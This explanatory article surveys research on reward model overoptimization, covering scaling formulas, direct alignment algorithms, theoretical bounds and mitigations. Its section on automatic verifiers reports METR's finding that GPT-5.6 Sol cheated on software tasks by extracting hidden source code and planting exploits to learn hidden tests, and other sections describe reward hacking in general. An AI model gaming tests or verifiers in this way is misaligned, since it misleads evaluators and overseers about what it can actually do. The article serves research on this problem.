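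Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, whose true reward they set to 0. Two formulas fit the results well:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · ln d)

Each method has its own α, which controls the early gain, and its own β, which controls the decline. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
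|---|---|---|
| Slope | α − 2βd | α − β − β ln d |
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| True reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance d at which the whole gain is lost | α/β | e^(α/β) |

Best-of-n thus loses its whole gain at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times. The position of the reinforcement learning peak is very sensitive to β. With α = 1, the peak is at 7.4 nats for β = 0.5 and at 20 nats for β = 0.4. But the peak is broad, so a developer who assumed β = 0.4 when the correct value was 0.5 would train much too far but still keep 82% of the best possible gain.

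Gao and colleagues chose these formulas by trying several forms, not by deriving them from a theorem. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't hold for very small changes. In both formulas, true reward falls to minus infinity as d grows, which is impossible if the true reward is bounded.

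Larger reward models made the peak higher and moved it further out. Under reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the reward model's size, while β shrank smoothly as size increased. More comparisons also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones made no difference.

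Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher true reward and gained less, but both reached their highest true reward at almost the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but not the true reward. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence, so it worked like early stopping. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the true reward and to damage it, so a safe KL limit for one method can't simply be applied to the other.

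These experiments measure only the gap between the proxy and the gold model, not the gap between people's choices and what they want.

### Training without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in direct alignment algorithms, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), even though these have no separate proxy score to exploit. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, they trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three algorithms (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 judged the summaries, and the resulting win rates served as the true reward.

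Gao's reinforcement learning formula fit these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of Gao's best-of-n formula, fit about equally well. The data therefore support a curve with a peak but don't determine which formula describes it.

Many runs with weak penalties reached their best win rate after a quarter of the first pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model's win rate declined almost immediately, while that of the largest model trained with IPO declined little or not at all. Policy size mattered more in these runs than in Gao's experiments, perhaps because the policy also acts as the reward model. Its log-probability ratio to the reference policy, multiplied by the penalty coefficient, is an implicit reward.

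Rafailov and colleagues trace the decline to poor data coverage. Suppose there are three possible answers and the data contain two comparisons between the first and second, with each winning once. If the reference policy is uniform, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the first two answers are equally likely. A policy that almost always gives the third answer, which nobody has judged, can therefore fit the data as well as one that splits its probability between the first two.

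### Newer measurements

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed. With M comparisons, the gain over the reference policy is at most

σ · √(2 · min(KL, ln(1 + 2pM)))

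Here σ is the standard deviation of true reward, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. The second term in the minimum arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the policy has no information about any others. Doubling this limit requires raising 1 + 2pM to its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, a gold model with 70 billion parameters supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons to proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The highest true reward under best-of-n grew in line with √ln M, which explained 97% to 99% of the variation when labels were exact and about 95% to 96% when they were noisy. With noisy labels and the smallest proxy, ln M fit just as well. The researchers also tested an idealized form of KL-regularized training that reweights existing answers, but they didn't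 train any policies.

The bound limits how high true reward can go, but it doesn't explain why true reward would fall. The proxy in the proof is the best estimate of true reward given the comparisons, so optimizing it with a larger KL budget never lowers expected true reward. Expected true reward can fall only if the proxy systematically overrates some answers.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, use human ratings instead of a gold model. They prove that when a policy moves slightly in the direction that raises proxy reward most for a given KL divergence, the true gain is approximately

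A · √KL + B · KL

This is Gao's best-of-n formula with α = A and β = −B, but here both coefficients can be calculated before any optimization. A is √2 times the covariance of the two rewards, divided by the proxy's standard deviation. B measures how the relationship between the rewards curves as proxy scores become extreme, and it is zero if the rewards are jointly normal.

Choi and colleagues used ratings of summaries, translations and stories to estimate the coefficients on 30% of the items. Their forecasts for the other 70% had smaller errors than forecasts based on A alone. When they trained a model with DPO, it achieved only about half the gain that the idealized path would give.

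The formula was checked only up to 0.10 nats, and even best-of-2 reaches about 0.19 nats. The formula can also badly misplace a peak. In the three-action problem with true reward (0, 3, 1), proxy (0, 2, 3) and a uniform reference policy, A is 0.88 and B is −0.72, so the formula puts the peak at 0.37 nats with a gain of 0.27. The actual peak is at 0.18 nats with a gain of 0.21.

Recent papers also differ on how general the rise and fall is. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it "an inevitable property of a broad class of inference-time mechanisms", including best-of-n. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that, under other conditions, the same analysis allows steady improvement, immediate decline, or decline followed by improvement. The second reading fits the theory better, because a proxy that adds a constant to the true reward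 gives every answer the wrong reward but never causes a decline.

The pattern recurs with newer kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer, and tested them on different questions. In the medical experiment, the true score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the proxy score rose to 72%. In the science experiment, the true score fell 22 points from its peak.

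*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used language models as judges that compare two stories and name the better one. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge trained smaller judges, which then trained story-writing policies through repeated rounds of DPO on fresh stories. On a fixed test set, judges that wrote out their reasoning agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that gave only a verdict. But the verdict-only judges produced policies with a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons.

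An earlier version of one reasoning judge, with 79.2% accuracy, also trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. This agrees with the theoretical result that average accuracy on fixed data doesn't determine the quality of the optimized policy. The reasoning and verdict-only judges were also trained by different methods, so the results don't show that reasoning is harmful. A different language model compared 80 pairs of the resulting stories and picked the one from the policy trained with the verdict-only judge 42 times, which is inconclusive.

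Under the reasoning judges, larger policies peaked earlier. The policy with 8 billion parameters peaked around step 130, the one with 4 billion around step 320, and the two smallest near the end of training, at about step 460. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size hardly affected the peak, but they located the peak by KL divergence instead of training steps, so the two results don't directly conflict.

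### Whether the premises hold

Skalse and colleagues proved that two rewards can be strictly unhackable on a finite set of policies without being equivalent. This exception doesn't apply to language models, because they give every text a positive probability. KL-regularized training preserves this property, since the optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by a positive factor.

The theorem for large sets of policies doesn't apply directly either. It requires a set that includes every small change to some policy's probabilities, and a network can't adjust each probability separately because it has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts. But the gradient version of the proof still works. A learned reward is unhackable only if the gradient of its return never points in a different direction from the gradient of the true return, whatever the network's parameters. Gao's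 curves also show hackable pairs, since a policy beyond the peak has a higher proxy return and a lower true return than the policy at the peak.

Penalties on actions and on occupancy are the same when a chatbot gives a single answer, but they differ when an agent uses tools or holds a conversation. The expected KL divergences of an agent's actions add up to the divergence between the two policies' complete transcripts, because users and tools respond to both policies by the same rules. For example, a divergence of 0.01 nats per action adds up to 5 nats over 500 actions, which is enough for the agent to produce only transcripts from a set that the reference policy produces 0.7% of the time.

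Bounded rewards rule out the infinite limits in the theorems on heavy tails, but losses can still be large. Several of those theorems also assume that the proxy's error is independent of the true reward, which is doubtful for learned rewards.

### Automatic verifiers and METR's measurement

In mathematics and programming, developers often replace the learned reward with an automatic verifier, such as a set of software tests. This removes errors from imitating human judgments, but the verifier is still a proxy. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, note that verifiers reward a final answer that passes the check, however the model reached it. A model can therefore earn full reward by guessing or misusing its tools.

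The AI evaluation organization METR (2026) encountered a related problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in working time for skilled people) that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests.

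| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* equates 270 hours with nearly seven working weeks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest is far beyond the range that its tasks can reliably measure, and excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several informative long tasks.

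The gap shows how much a score can depend on whether the verifier detects cheating. It doesn't show that a particular training reward caused the cheating. METR tested a finished model, and it believes that the wording of prompts and tasks also affects how often models cheat. The gap also doesn't establish reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, which requires a lower true return than the reference policy's, because a model that cheats often may still solve more tasks honestly than the model it started from.

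### Which practices the theory supports

The theorems support several common precautions, but each guarantee depends on something that developers rarely know.

| Practice | Theoretical support | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | A small divergence limits the change in true reward | True reward is light-tailed |
| Chi-squared penalty | Limits the loss of true reward | The developer knows the proxy's correlation with true reward under the reference policy |
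| Early stopping | Prevents a loss before the stopping point | The developer has a valid upper bound on the angle between the rewards |
| Conservative reward | The policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well | The penalty is at least as large as the reward model's possible error |
| New comparisons during training | Reduces the decline | The same fitted curve applies in every round |

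A penalty can also be too strong. In one experiment, Raychev and colleagues lowered the penalty coefficient from 0.1 to 0.002, and the policy's peak rating rose from 357 to 1,122 points on a chess-style scale. In their smoothed records, the policy at the higher peak was within about 1 nat of the reference policy, so training may have ended before the true reward could decline.

Developers make a reward conservative by lowering the scores of answers the reward model is uncertain about. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) does this with several reward models in Gao's setup. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) first finds that, under several reward models, accuracy on school math rises and then falls with n in best-of-n selection. It then subtracts an estimate of uncertainty from each answer's score before selection. Neither method automatically satisfies the theorem's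 assumption. For example, if all the models in an ensemble overrate the same answer, their scores agree and the penalty stays small.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) used a gold model to test whether retraining the reward model in rounds brings the benefit that Gao and colleagues had calculated. The decline shrank from round to round, but improvements began to level off after three. Gao and colleagues had expected their formula to fail beyond some number of rounds.

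### How much worst-case theorems predict

A skeptic can argue that these theorems predict little about an actual training run. Almost every learned reward is strictly hackable, including excellent ones, so hackability can't predict which runs will fail. Theorems about tails and coverage prove that some reward models lead to terrible policies, but a developer's particular reward model may not be one of them. The measured losses also vary widely, from 22 points in the science experiment with rubrics to about 3 points in the medical one and almost none for the largest IPO model.

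One reply is that optimization makes rare errors common, so the worst case matters more for an optimized policy than for a randomly chosen one. The theorems also give developers good reason not to rely on average accuracy, as the experiments with language model judges illustrate.

This reply justifies caution but doesn't help predict the outcome of a training run. The numerical predictions that have held up, such as the growth with √ln M and the gain from very light optimization, came from models of typical rewards or from measured ratings, not from worst-case analysis. To predict where true reward will peak in a particular run, a developer still needs some measurements of it. In the medical experiment with rubrics, the proxy score kept rising for 360 steps after the true score had peaked.
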